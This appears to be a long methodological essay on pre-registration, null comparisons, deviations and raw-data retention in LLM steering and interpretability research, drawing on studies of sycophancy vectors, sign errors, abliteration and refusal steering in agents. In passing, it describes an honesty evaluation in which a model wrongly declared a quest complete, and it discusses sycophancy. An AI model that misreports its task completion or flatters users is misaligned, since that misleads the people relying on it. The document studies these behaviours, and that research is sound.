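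A stopping rule matters because a team could otherwise add 50 questions at a time until the result passes. Stating in advance what each result would mean stops a team from explaining away a failure. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* did this with a table, written before one of its experiments, of what three rival hypotheses predicted.

### SteerCheck: one vector against 960 others

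Even if a drop in sycophancy was predicted in a registration, any strong push to the model's activations might have caused it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) registered a demanding test of this possibility in their preprint, *SteerCheck*. They used contrastive activation addition to build an anti-sycophancy vector for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, added it at layer 28, and measured how far it moved the logit difference between two answers on 128 questions. They then did the same with 960 null directions.

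The comparison is only fair if the doses are comparable. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so Luo and colleagues matched the vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They ran each vector on neutral prompts and adjusted its dose until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. The measure of change is the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

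where $p(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ without steering and $q(x)$ its probability with steering. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If two tokens start out equally likely and steering changes the odds to 71% and 29%, it is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.71} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.29} \approx 0.097$$

The team accepted a dose if the average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. For small doses, the divergence is roughly

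$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

where $c$ is the dose and the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. A vector whose $v^{\top} F v$ is four times another's therefore gets half the dose. The search for doses never touched the sycophancy questions, so nobody could tune a dose to improve the result. The match does depend on which neutral prompts the team picked.

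Luo and colleagues used three families of null directions, with 320 vectors in each. The first contains purely random directions. The second contains random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most, which makes them more like directions the model uses. For the third, they rebuilt the steering vector from the same contrast pairs with scrambled labels, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which half to subtract from the other.

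The real vector had to beat every family on both the average effect over the 128 questions and the seventh-lowest effect. The second statistic guards against a vector that helps on average but does harm on a minority of questions. If any of these six comparisons failed, the whole test failed.

| Null family | 95th percentile of average effects | Vectors that matched the real effect of 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Share with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
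|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

On the average effect, the vector passed against two families and failed against the scrambled labels. It failed against all three on the seventh-lowest effect, which was −1.5, meaning that steering moved the answer at least 1.5 logits in the wrong direction on at least seven questions. The registered verdict was therefore negative. Luo and colleagues had never measured how reliably the seventh-lowest effect would detect a good vector, so they read this as a failure to establish that the vector is specific rather than as evidence that it isn't.

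Reversing the vector moved the answers by −3.90, so it clearly has an effect. But random vectors also had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's, which a researcher comparing only with an unsteered model would have attributed to anti-sycophancy.

### How many null directions are enough

The p-values in the table come from counting. If $k$ of $B$ null directions do at least as well as the real vector, then

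$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ null directions, the p-value can't fall below $1/(B+1)$, even if none of them matches the real vector. Luo and colleagues started with 100 draws per family, so the minimum p-value was 1/101, or about 0.0099, which would just pass a threshold of 0.01.

However, they also corrected for making three comparisons, using Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 3 and the next by 2, leaves the largest alone, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. With 100 draws, the best possible outcome is then 3/101, or about 0.03. The screen could not have passed whatever the vector did. Solving

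$$\frac{3}{B+1} \le 0.01$$

gives at least 299 draws. With exactly 299 the best value is 0.01, which a rule demanding less than 0.01 would still reject, so the 320 that the team used is a safer number. It gives 3/321, or 0.0093.

By the same formula, the scrambled labels came close to passing. Four vectors matched the real one, so $p$ = 5/321, or 0.016. If only two had matched it, $p$ would have been 0.0093 and the scrambled labels would have passed.

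The correction for multiple comparisons was arguably unnecessary. It guards against the extra chances of a lucky pass that come with several comparisons, but requiring every comparison to pass already makes a lucky pass less likely. The correction is needed to claim a win against one family alone. The vector would have failed without it too, since 0.016 is the uncorrected p-value. Extra draws wouldn't have helped with the seventh-lowest effect either, because they give the p-value finer resolution without adding test questions.

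### Why scrambled vectors resemble the real one

Luo and colleagues then asked why the scrambled labels did so well. Scrambling is meant to remove what the labels had in common, and it does so on average over many scrambles, but any single scrambled vector can keep much of it.

Suppose there are 100 contrast pairs. Each pair's difference has a part of size 3 along a direction that all pairs share, and a part of size 4 in some direction of its own. With the correct labels, averaging keeps the shared part at 3, while the individual parts mostly cancel and leave about $4/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.4. Now toss the coins. An exact 50–50 split would remove the shared part, but a split of 55 to 45 is more typical, and it leaves $3 \times 10/100$, or 0.3. The individual parts still leave about 0.4. The scrambled vector is short, but its cosine similarity to the shared direction is

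$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}} = 0.6$$

and matching the doses scales it back up to full strength. More pairs don't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. The typical similarity depends only on how much of each difference lies along the shared direction, which is 3 out of 5 in this example. For Qwen's layer 28, the same ratio was 0.61, and the similarities of the scrambled vectors had a standard deviation of 0.58. The coin can also land the other way, so the family contains near-copies of the real vector and near-copies of its opposite.

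All four scrambled vectors that matched the real vector's effect had a similarity to the real vector between 0.80 and 0.93. Effects levelled off as similarity rose. Scrambled vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of the real effect on average, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. The test was therefore partly comparing the real vector with close approximations of it. The test is still valid if the halves of each pair would be interchangeable when the vector is meaningless, but it can't easily distinguish a good vector from a fairly good one.

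This comparison has a second limitation. In the contrast pairs, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". A vector that represented only the word "No" would also lose its direction when the labels were scrambled, so even a clear pass wouldn't have shown that the vector represented sycophancy.

The similarity analysis was not pre-registered. The team could run it later because they had stored the random seed and could rebuild all 960 null directions exactly. The paper labels it as a later analysis, keeps the original p-value and leaves the verdict negative. The team could have argued that the scrambled labels were an unfair comparison and dropped them, which would have turned a failure on the average effect into a pass.

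### Positive controls and mixed verdicts

A negative verdict is uninformative if no vector could pass the test. Luo and colleagues therefore registered a further study with positive controls, which they ran after the sycophancy test. For both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they built one vector to make the model continue English text in French and another to reduce toxic language. The French vector passed in both models, and the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three results still passed in a sensitivity analysis that allowed small departures from the assumption that pairs are interchangeable.

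The test used for the controls was also slightly different. It had 512 questions and 999 draws per family, and the scrambling reversed the labels of exactly half the pairs in each block of 16. In the example with 100 pairs, an even split removes the shared part. The controls show that a test of this kind can be passed, but their test may have been easier than the one the sycophancy vector failed.

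Three follow-up studies asked whether the sycophancy result would hold elsewhere, and they disagree with each other:

- On 1,024 new factual claims, the vector built for Qwen shifted the answer scores in the right direction, but the vectors for DeepSeek and Gemma 3 27B did not pass. Accuracy failed to improve reliably in any of the three models.
- The team then asked about 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In both models, and on both ways of scoring answers, steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user. In three of these four cases it also lowered the score when the user was right by more than the registered margin, as a vector for disagreeing with people would. The exception was Qwen under one scoring method, and even there the number of wrong users it corrected went from 51 to 50.
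- When three people graded free-text answers, the results flipped. DeepSeek gave the correct fact to wrong users 17 percentage points more often, without a significant loss for users who were right, and passed. Qwen gained 2 points and failed. The team had planned to extend this with an LLM judge, but the judge scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement with the human graders, against a registered minimum of 0.80, so its results count only as exploratory.

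Reporting only the score for correcting wrong users would have suggested success in both models. The registration made such selective reporting hard because it listed the other outcomes in advance and specified which combination would count as success.

### Six predictions with numerical bars

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) uses pre-registration to test a common assumption in interpretability, that finding where a model makes a decision also tells you where to change it. The preprint studies sign errors in five models on two mathematical tasks, determinants and integration by parts. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus sign where a plus belonged. The rest of its working was correct.

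Agarwal and colleagues used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose layers, find a direction that separates minus from plus, and set the passing thresholds. They committed these choices and the held-out cases to a repository, one model at a time, between 31 August and 15 September 2026. They then tested each threshold once on the 2,253 held-out cases.

| Prediction | Example of a bar and its result | Models that passed |
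|---|---|---|
| The model settles on a sign in its late layers | Llama: layer 60 or later in at least 60% of cases; result 79% | 3 of 5 |
| The chosen layers push towards the sign it writes | Llama: average push above 0 at layers 77 and 79; result +1.07 and +1.72 | 4 of 5 |
| One direction separates minus from plus | Llama: correct order in at least 70% of pairs of cases; result 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Removing the signal weakens the written sign | Gemma: average change of −1.5 logits or lower; result −1.24, a near miss | 4 of 5 |
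| The signal affects correct answers in the registered way | Mistral: at least 40% of correct answers broken; result 74% | 4 of 4 |
| Steering flips wrong signs and a random vector doesn't | Mistral: at least 20% flipped on determinants; result 58% | 5 of 5 |

The team registered a prediction that steering would fail on Phi-4, flipping no more than 10% of its errors, even though the model almost always settles on the sign late. Six of 145 errors flipped, or 4%. This is good evidence that a decision can have a clear location and that steering there can still fail to change it. The team had already explored Phi-4 on the discovery batch, so the result probably shows that a known failure repeats on new problems, which is less impressive than predicting the failure from theory.

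Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed, five nearly did, and one failed. The total includes Llama's steering test, which the team added after the freeze and labels exploratory; without it, 22 of 28 passed. The predictions also differed between models more than is clear from the summary. For Phi, the third concerned the effect of removing single layers, and the fifth used wrong answers instead of correct ones. Some criteria were also much easier to meet than others, such as requiring only an average above zero. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that a test is more severe when the registered claim is more specific.

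The verdict rules differed too. On integration by parts, both Phi and Mistral fell short of their thresholds for late decisions (92% against 95% for Phi, and 56% against 60% for Mistral). Phi's result counts as a pass and Mistral's as a near miss, because Phi's registration had a rule for pooling the two tasks.

The authors had frozen layers 55 and 58 for Gemma, but layers 58 and 60 were the strongest in the held-out data. They scored the frozen layers anyway, to their disadvantage, and recorded four near misses. They gave no verdict on the fifth prediction for Gemma because they had withdrawn its bar on the day of the freeze, before measuring anything.

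The direction represents minus signs, whether or not they are mistakes, and passing the steering bar didn't show this. At the highest dose on determinants, steering made 131 of the 138 correct minus signs in Llama's answers wrong, but none of its 72 correct plus signs.

### Showing that the plan came first

A registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework puts its own time stamp on a plan, so the author can't quietly change the date. The time stamp proves that the plan existed at that time, but not that the experiment came later. Van Miltenburg and colleagues name two ways researchers can cheat: they can register a study they have already run, or register several versions and cite the one that fits. Researchers can keep registrations private until they choose to release them, so a reader may never see the unused versions.

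Agarwal and colleagues relied on git, which most programmers use to record successive versions of their files. Each saved version, or commit, has an ID computed from its contents, its date and the previous commit's ID, so altering an old version changes every later ID. But the date comes from the author's own computer, and an author can rebuild the entire history with false dates before showing it to anyone. A commit is much better evidence of when it was made once it is on a public server, where strangers can copy it and the server keeps its own records. Agarwal and colleagues report that they uploaded each plan before the corresponding held-out run.

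A published hash lets a team commit to a plan without revealing it. Once the plan is released, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the plan has changed. But a hash doesn't show when it was made. *What Does a Harness Repair?* gives a hash of its plan and the time of its freeze to the second, but if the hash first appears in the finished paper, it shows only that the plan hasn't changed since the paper came out. An easy fix is to deposit the hash of the plan and the code with a registry before the run.

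A shortened hash is easier to forge than a full one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a thorough ledger of its registered protocols, including one that the researchers never ran and one with a null result, but it identifies some of them by only the first eight characters of a hash. There are only about 4.3 billion such strings, so someone could write a false plan and vary the spacing until the first eight characters matched, which would take an ordinary computer less than an hour. The ledger identifies other protocols by sixteen characters, which almost no one could match this way.

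*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) ties the plan to the results more directly. The study had a language model play a text adventure and recorded how often it wrongly declared the quest complete. Each log contains the ID of the code version that produced it and a flag for unsaved changes. Bronder committed the rules for the second series at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026, and the main run started 18 seconds later. Its log contains that commit's ID and shows no unsaved changes. Because the ID depends on the contents of the files, the log, if genuine, shows that the rules existed when the run began. Bronder discloses that the evidence is weaker for other parts of the study. The rules for the first series date from the middle of its run, though before anyone had read the outputs, and the log of a side experiment shows unsaved changes.

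Bronder's claim that forging this order would mean fabricating many hours of model output seems too strong. The ID is one field in a file on the author's computer, so someone could run the experiment, write the rules afterwards, and edit the field before publishing the logs and their hashes. Bronder acknowledges that no outside registry was used and plans to use one for the next series.

None of these methods can rule out a private run before the plan was registered. Such a run could take only minutes, for example to put 200 questions to a model that anyone can download. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on material that didn't exist when they registered, such as questions that someone else writes afterwards or a model released later.

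## Deviations, refuted predictions and the limits of a registration

A registration lets readers compare what a team planned with what it did. Where the two differ, a claim may still count as a confirmed prediction, depending on what the team changed and whether it had already seen the results. A registration is also useful when a prediction fails, because without a record the team could quietly replace that prediction with one that fits the results.

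### Four kinds of deviation

Deviations are least worrying when a team makes them before seeing the data, because the results can't have influenced them. For example, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, a study of SAE features in Gemma, first calculated its sample size from activations recorded before a layer, although the SAE was built for activations after that layer. The author corrected the plan before taking the main measurements.

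The other kinds are changes made after seeing the data, rules that turn out not to apply, and steps that nobody carried out. All three occurred in the experiment reported in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by a single independent researcher. Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, and Fafuła tested whether it has side effects. Each model read a briefing on a Polish company and bet on whether the company's shares would rise or fall that week. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its own bet. Fafuła compared the ordinary and abliterated versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model, with 5,400 bets from each version.

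One of the three registered predictions held. The refusal-free versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

Fafuła also predicted that the ordinary versions would state a confidence of 0.45 or less more often than the refusal-free ones. Such bets made up at most 0.2% of any version's bets, and neither Gemma version made any, so the threshold could hardly test the prediction. After seeing the data, he tried a threshold of 0.60. The refusal-free Gemma then made 30% of its bets at low confidence and the ordinary one 16%, the opposite of what he had predicted. He reports both thresholds and labels the second exploratory. If the result at 0.60 had supported the prediction, an author without a registration could have presented 0.60 as the planned threshold.

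A registration can name a fallback in case a planned measure can't be used. In the SAE study, the author planned to check how unusual the test points were, using a measure that requires an estimate of how 2,304 numbers vary together. The study had only 390 activations, too few for a stable estimate, and the registration named a simpler measure for that case. Comparing 390 with 2,304 beforehand would have shown that the preferred measure could not work.

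Fafuła's remaining prediction was that the refusal-free versions would use fewer words of doubt when arguing against their own bets. The registration required him to save the list of these words before the run, but he didn't settle on it until afterwards. The table shows how much the lack of a saved list matters. Each number is the change in matching words per 100 from the ordinary version to the refusal-free one.

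| Words counted | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, such as "risk" and "doubt" | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concession, such as "although" and "despite" | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Both | +0.43 | −1.17 |

Counting only the uncertainty words supports the prediction for both models, but counting both kinds of words contradicts it for Gemma. Fafuła rightly reports all three versions and treats the prediction as exploratory, since his choice of word list could have determined the result for Gemma.

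He also discarded an entire run because the refusal-free Gemma came with an outdated chat template, which wrapped the system prompt in brackets and turned its line breaks into visible codes. Fafuła collected all 5,400 bets again with the correct template, and the main effect was stronger in the rerun. Discarding a finished run can be a way to hide an unwelcome result, but readers can check the fault in the template without looking at the bets.

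### Why a ratio at one dose can mislead

Pinto (2026), in *ACTIVATION STEERING TRANSFER TO AGENTS*, lists 47 registered designs for a single project, so far more plans could go wrong. He asked whether a steering dose chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, repeatedly reasoning, calling tools and reading their output. He steered refusal up or down in six models, for eight combinations of model and direction.

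In an earlier preprint, Pinto had summarised this comparison with a ratio of two effects at the same dose:

$$T = \frac{\text{effect in the agent setting}}{\text{effect in chat}}$$

The ratio can change with the dose even if the agent setting does nothing except shift the curve. Suppose that the share of answers with the target behaviour at dose $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (m/c)^6}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, the dose that produces half of the full effect. Let $m$ be 5 in chat and 6 in the agent setting. At a dose of 4, the shares are 21% in chat and 8% in the agent setting, so $T$ is 0.39. At a dose of 10, they are 98% and 96%, and $T$ is 0.97. One researcher would conclude that the agent setting removes most of the effect, and another that it hardly matters.

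Pinto therefore steered at five or more doses in each setting, fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results, and compared the midpoints:

$$dEC_{50} = m_{\text{agent}} - m_{\text{chat}}$$

A positive difference means that the agent needs a larger dose than the chat model to reach half the full effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, this midpoint rose from 4.8 in the chat model to 5.9 in the agent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steered towards refusal, it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. The ratio would have hidden this contrast. Depending on the dose, it ran from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama and from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen, and it crossed 1 in all five combinations that Pinto scored. At one dose for each model, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.04, with overlapping intervals, although the midpoints had moved in opposite directions. Pinto found that pair by searching through 80 pairs, nine of which had overlapping intervals. The search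 shows that such coincidences can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common.

The new paper replaces the earlier preprint and lists the preprint's errors. Pinto had written that the models showed no universal sign, although all six of his ratios were positive. A ratio of 0.43 means a weaker effect, not a reversed one. He also gave the difference between 1.45 and 0.78 as 0.57, a figure from another calculation. The correct difference is 0.67.

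### An exclusion and a failed prediction

The largest positive shift in the new data was +20.4, for OLMo 2 7B steered towards refusal. Pinto excluded it under a rule he had fixed before comparing any of these summaries. In the agent setting, the measured effect was nearly complete at a dose of 30 and had vanished at 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The software fitted a falling curve to these points, with its midpoint at 37.1, a dose he never tested. Taking the midpoint as the dose where the measured response crosses one half gives a shift of −3.6, so the data don't settle the direction of the shift.

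The exclusion hurt Pinto's attempt to show that the shift can go either way, because it left Llama as his only positive case. That case depends on which of his rules he applies. His main analysis fits the curve to every dose, but two of his registrations also require him to drop doses above a validity limit. Without those doses, Llama's shift is +1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59 that includes zero. Pinto kept all the doses because the rule to do so was in force before he had paid for any data, and he reports both results. Still, a registration with two conflicting rules leaves the analyst free to choose between them.

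Pinto also tried to predict the shifts from a measurement taken before the model wrote any text. The measurement ranked the shifts of four models perfectly, and then those of five. These rankings are limited evidence, because a meaningless measurement has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models correctly and a 1 in 120 chance with five, and the chance that at least one measurement succeeds rises if a researcher tries several.

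Before testing Gemma 3 12B, Pinto registered that its shift would be positive and that, after adjusting for the models' different dose scales, it would be the largest of six. Both predictions were wrong. The shift was −886 (interval −945 to −806), and the adjusted value was −0.22, below Llama's +0.08. The raw shift is so large because Gemma's doses run into the thousands. The agent setting reached half the full effect at 62% of the dose needed in the chat setting. Pinto calls the predictor refuted, which is fair, because one new model is enough to show that a formula can get the direction wrong.

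### Rules that cannot fail

A registered rule has no effect unless the code applies it. Pinto had required steering to change refusal by at least 25 percentage points in chat and to beat random vectors before a model could enter the study. His code checked only the 25-point threshold. When he later applied the random-vector condition, it removed one combination, which had not shown a clear shift.

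Pinto then looked for similar gaps across the whole project by comparing every registered outcome with the text his code could output. The register contained 299 decision rules with 569 different outcome labels. In finished studies, 12 outcomes had no code that could report them. Eight of these had an explanation, such as belonging to a stage he never launched. The other four were the two possible outcomes of each of two rules in a study of whether reusing stored computations between an agent's turns changes the results. He wrote the missing code and both predictions came true, but he had already seen the data, so he doesn't count them as blind tests.

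Those two rules couldn't report success or failure, which at least made them neutral. A rule that can report success but not failure is worse. Suppose a team registers that a drop in sycophancy of 10 points or more means "support" and anything less means "no support", but its script prints only "support" or "inconclusive". The script can't report the registered failure, whatever the model does, so the rule tests nothing. The first design of SteerCheck had the opposite fault, since 100 random vectors per family were too few for any steering vector to pass. A team can catch both faults before the experiment by feeding its scoring code invented data for each registered outcome.

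Pinto's census can miss such faults. An early version matched labels so loosely that it counted all 40 outcomes missing at the time as present. He tightened the matching and confirmed that the census found all 170 outcomes his code was known to have reported. But the census only searches for labels, so it counts a label as present even if that line of code never runs. It also skips 41 labels that are ordinary words, such as "pass", because they could appear in the code for other reasons.

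Pinto also registered an experiment that he never ran. He planned to change the format of the agent's instructions, keep the task information the same, and see whether the midpoint moved. A cheap preliminary check failed in all six cases he tried, so he followed the plan and did not spend the estimated $205 on the experiment. He could have run part of it using only the first readout from the check, but he refused because he would have been choosing that readout after seeing which one worked. As a result, he has no direct evidence that the format causes the shift, and he presents the paper as a measurement study.

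A strict rule can also waste an experiment. The study of stored computations produced 14,800 rollouts, half with reuse and half without. One half covered 200 questions and the other 199. Because the registration required both halves to cover identical questions, Pinto did not score the study's main questions. A rule to compare only the questions that appear in both halves would have avoided this.

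### When the registered predictions fail

The SAE study measured holonomy, which is how far a pair of reference directions turns when carried around a tiny loop in activation space. The author predicted that loops in the plane of two active features would show at least 25% more rotation per unit of area than loops in the plane of one active and one inactive feature. Across 390 starting points, the loops for two active features showed about 26% less.

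*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* gives the difference on a logarithmic scale, where a 25% increase is +0.223. The estimate was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. The registered verdict was "falsified" because the whole interval lay below +0.223. A precise estimate of zero would have received the same verdict, since the registration had no separate rule for a reversal. The whole interval also lies below zero, so the direction of the reversal is clear. Its size would count as inconclusive under the same threshold with the sign reversed, because −0.223 falls inside the interval.

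A registered study can also end with no supported hypothesis. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied how a chat model's confidence changes when a user pushes back, comparing the confidence the model states with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether the answer is correct. Tran registered two hypotheses: that the probe would predict correctness better than stated confidence after a user argued for a wrong answer, and that such persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's estimate. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and stated confidence fell by 0.17. The registered verdict for this case was to continue with no surviving hypothesis.

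Tran then explored the data further and labels these results as exploratory. Of 200 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, 65 went from wrong to right when the user stated the correct answer, and none did when the user only asked again. The probe's score also rose on answers that stayed wrong, in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Tran had calculated the scores on the same questions used to train the probe. On new questions, the pattern held clearly for only two of six models and reversed for two others.

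Two later registered studies tested a narrower claim about errors that had survived one request to answer again. Under both registrations, the claim would fail for a model if any follow-up that didn't contain an answer corrected 15% or more of that model's errors. No follow-up reached 15% under the registered scoring method, which searches the reply for the correct answer. In the second study, the highest rate for Llama 3 8B was 15 of 160, or 9%.

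The result for Llama depends on the scorer. Tran had also planned to use an LLM judge, but it missed its registered standard for accuracy, so the text search remained the main method. The count for Llama was 24 of 160 when using the judge's labels and a model's reading of the answers on which the judge and the text search disagreed. This is exactly 15%, enough for the claim to fail, though by the same labels nine of the 24 answers had been correct from the start. The registration specifies which scorer to use for the verdict, but it isn't evidence of which scorer is right.

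### Should a deviation cost a study its confirmed results?

Fafuła and Pinto disclose their deviations and argue that the main results survive. *What Does a Harness Repair?* applies a stricter rule. In the last of its four studies, an automatic search for better prompts used sets of examples with different balances between two answers. The team had not committed its render hashes (presumably fingerprints of the finished prompts) before the first replication call, so the paper calls all the results of that study descriptive. The estimates were consistent, with 80:20 searches leading to worse recognition of the rarer answer than 50:50 searches in all four tests.

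By that standard, Fafuła's one confirmed prediction would be descriptive too. He had planned to combine the five bets on each company in each week into one. Instead, he analysed individual bets and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole weeks. He argues that this is more cautious, and he is probably right, because it treats the data as 18 independent weeks rather than 1,080 independent company-week pairs. Still, he judged the change harmless himself, and he benefited from it.

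The stricter rule takes that decision away from the author, but it treats every deviation alike. Fafuła's list also includes a typing error, which gave the start date of a study of Saturdays as 1 March 2026, a Sunday. An error like that should not downgrade a result. Downgrading results for every disclosed deviation also gives authors a reason to disclose fewer. It would be better to downgrade only the claims that a deviation could have affected, and to report the registered analysis beside the one that replaced it.

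### Objections to registration

Authors can run an experiment privately and register it afterwards, and no proof of timing can rule this out. Automation makes it even easier. In Pinto's project, an AI system wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and scored the outcomes, while he set the direction and decided what to claim. He says that most registrations came before their data, and the register marks those that didn't.

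The objection is much stronger against predictions that succeed than against those that fail. Someone who already knew that Gemma's shift was negative is unlikely to have registered a prediction that it would be positive. Testing on newer material helps answer the objection for successful predictions. *What Does a Harness Repair?* cites a study by Thomas and colleagues that used the first eligible model released after the plan, and acknowledges that its own registrations protect the decision rules but don't rule out tuning to particular models.

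A team can also register a bad measure and follow the plan perfectly. The holonomy result may be an example. The measure is supposed to capture rotation, but going around the loop can also stretch and skew the reference directions. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* reports a check, made after the main analysis, in which the difference in overall distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the result. The reversal may therefore partly reflect something other than rotation. Registration doesn't validate a measure. Researchers need a pilot for that, and it has to use the right models. Fafuła ran one, but on two models compressed with different tools, and its main finding didn't hold up on clean copies.

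Long registers are hard for readers to check. Pinto's contains 47 designs, 299 decision rules and 66 threats to validity. His draft of the methods once described only 10 of the 44 designs that existed at the time. He relies on automated checks to keep the paper and the register consistent, but these can fail too. One that was meant to check a figure caption read the wrong file. Its test used the same wrong file, so both passed, although the published caption was missing its earlier warning that the main claims exclude the data shown. A separate review found the mistake. The SAE study, with three hypotheses and four possible verdicts, is much easier to follow. A project that needs hundreds of rules could at least mark the few that decide its main claims.

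Finally, exploration may be a better use of a researcher's time than registering hypotheses. Tran's most useful finding, that models respond to the answer a user states far more than to the pushback itself, came from exploration after both registered hypotheses had failed. But the probe pattern came from the same exploration and looked just as solid, holding in 24 of 24 cases, until Tran tried new questions. Because new data are easy to collect in this field, a team can explore freely and then register only the claims it wants others to rely on.

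## Raw records: what must be kept for a number to be checked

Readers can compare a registered plan with what a team did only if the team kept its raw records, the stored data behind each reported number. In the invented experiment that cut sycophantic answers from 60% to 35%, the raw record for the 35% is a file with 200 entries, one for each steered answer. Each entry contains the question, the model's answer, the settings that produced the answer, and the answer's score.

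Raw records contain the individual answers behind a reported number. Released code can't replace them, because running it produces new answers that may differ from the paper's. A summary table can't either, because readers can't recover the 70 answers behind "35%". Figures are worse, because readers often have to estimate even the averages from the height of a bar. A spreadsheet published with a paper can look like raw data but still be a summary, if each row averages hundreds of answers.

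A summary contains only the statistics its author thought to compute. Pinto, who compared steering doses in chat and in an agent, at first stored the variance of an effect but not its mean, so he wrote in an earlier version of his paper that no mean was available. He could add it later because he still had the rollouts. He also went back to the 79 rollout files of his previous project, which contain 349,843 records, to check whether they could have supplied the dose curves in his new paper. Of the 25 combinations of model, steering direction and layer tested at several doses in both settings, only one had a suitable range of doses, so the old records couldn't have replaced the new runs he paid for.

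### What to record for one steered answer

The table lists what a team needs to store for each rollout, with possible entries for the sycophancy experiment.

| Field | Possible entry | Fault that could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, revision and hash of the weights file | The developer has replaced the file under the same name |
| Prompt | Tokenizer version, and the full text after the chat template | The template inserts today's date |
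| Computation | Numerical precision, GPU type, batch size, software versions | An update changes the rounding and, with it, some answers |
| Vector | The file and its hash | The script loads a vector from an earlier attempt |
| Layer | Output of layer 15, counting from 0 | The vector comes from one layer and goes into the next |
| Token positions | Every token after the prompt | The vector lands on padding, the filler that makes prompts equally long |
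| Dose | −5 times a vector of length 1 | Two experiments with the same dose push with different force |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, seed 7, at most 300 tokens | The best of several draws passes for the only one |
| Output | The whole text and the reason it ended | The answer stops just before the model corrects the user |
| Judge | Model version, instructions and full reply | The script reads "not sycophantic" as "sycophantic" |

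The strength of a steering intervention depends on the length of the direction as well as the dose, so the records must identify the direction too. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered four models with 300 SAE features each to test whether a feature's side effects can be predicted before anyone uses it. The dose was 1 in the main experiments. In three of the models, the sampled features' directions all had the same length, so every feature got an equal push. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lengths had a standard deviation of 26% of the mean, so the same dose pushed some features considerably harder than others. To repeat one of those interventions, a reader needs the exact direction, or the SAE release and the feature's number.

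Saving the full prompts lets researchers check whether their conditions differ only as intended. Pinto designed his chat and agent prompts to carry the same information and differ only in format. He later rebuilt the prompts for 1,400 combinations of model and question and found that the task instructions were identical byte for byte, but the chat prompts also contained a line encouraging compliance that the agent prompts lacked. The difference he measured therefore combines the effect of the agent format with the effect of dropping that line.

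Some fields record only what the researcher asked for. Pinto points out that a pinned revision shows which model file the script requested, while only a check made on the running machine shows which one it loaded. Similarly, a script may request a dose of −5 but, because of a bug, add the vector twice. A team can catch this by saving the length of the change it made to the activation at the steered layer. For a vector of length 1, the change should have a length of 5. A length of 10 would reveal the bug, and a length of 0 would mean that the model ran without steering.

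A team that forgets to record a field may be unable to recover it later. Pinto did not record how many turns each agent run took, although one of his safeguards matters only in the later turns. He can therefore give only a lower bound on how often runs reached those turns. The bound is 73% for Llama but 4% for one of the other combinations in his main results.

### Runs that failed or were replaced

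The team also needs a log with an entry for every launch, because a complete set of rollouts from one run doesn't show whether the team picked that run out of 320. Each entry includes the start time, the code version, the settings, how the run ended and which run replaced it, if any.

Partial outputs are worth keeping too. Suppose a run crashes after 120 of the 200 questions and the team starts over. If the first 120 answers were about as sycophantic as the same 120 in the second run, the restart made no difference. Without the partial outputs, a reader has to trust that the team would also have restarted a run that was giving the results it wanted.

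Even a team that deletes nothing can lose track of a failure in a later step of the analysis. Pinto's software built its list of doses from the answers that had passed a coherence check. When he steered OLMo 2 7B towards refusal at a dose of 43, none of the 200 chat answers passed, so the dose disappeared from the chat data. In the agent setting, two of the 200 answers passed, so the dose stayed. The software couldn't estimate the uncertainty of this point and assigned the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight in the curve. Pinto had already excluded this combination of model and behaviour from his main claims, and he didn't find the fault in any combination he had kept. Saving the list of planned doses separately from the results would have made the missing dose obvious.

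### Why the same code can give different answers

A team that publishes its code, the model revision and the random seed might think it has no need to store the answers as well. But rounding can make the same code return different answers. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent 256 and 258 but nothing in between. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so the order of a sum matters:

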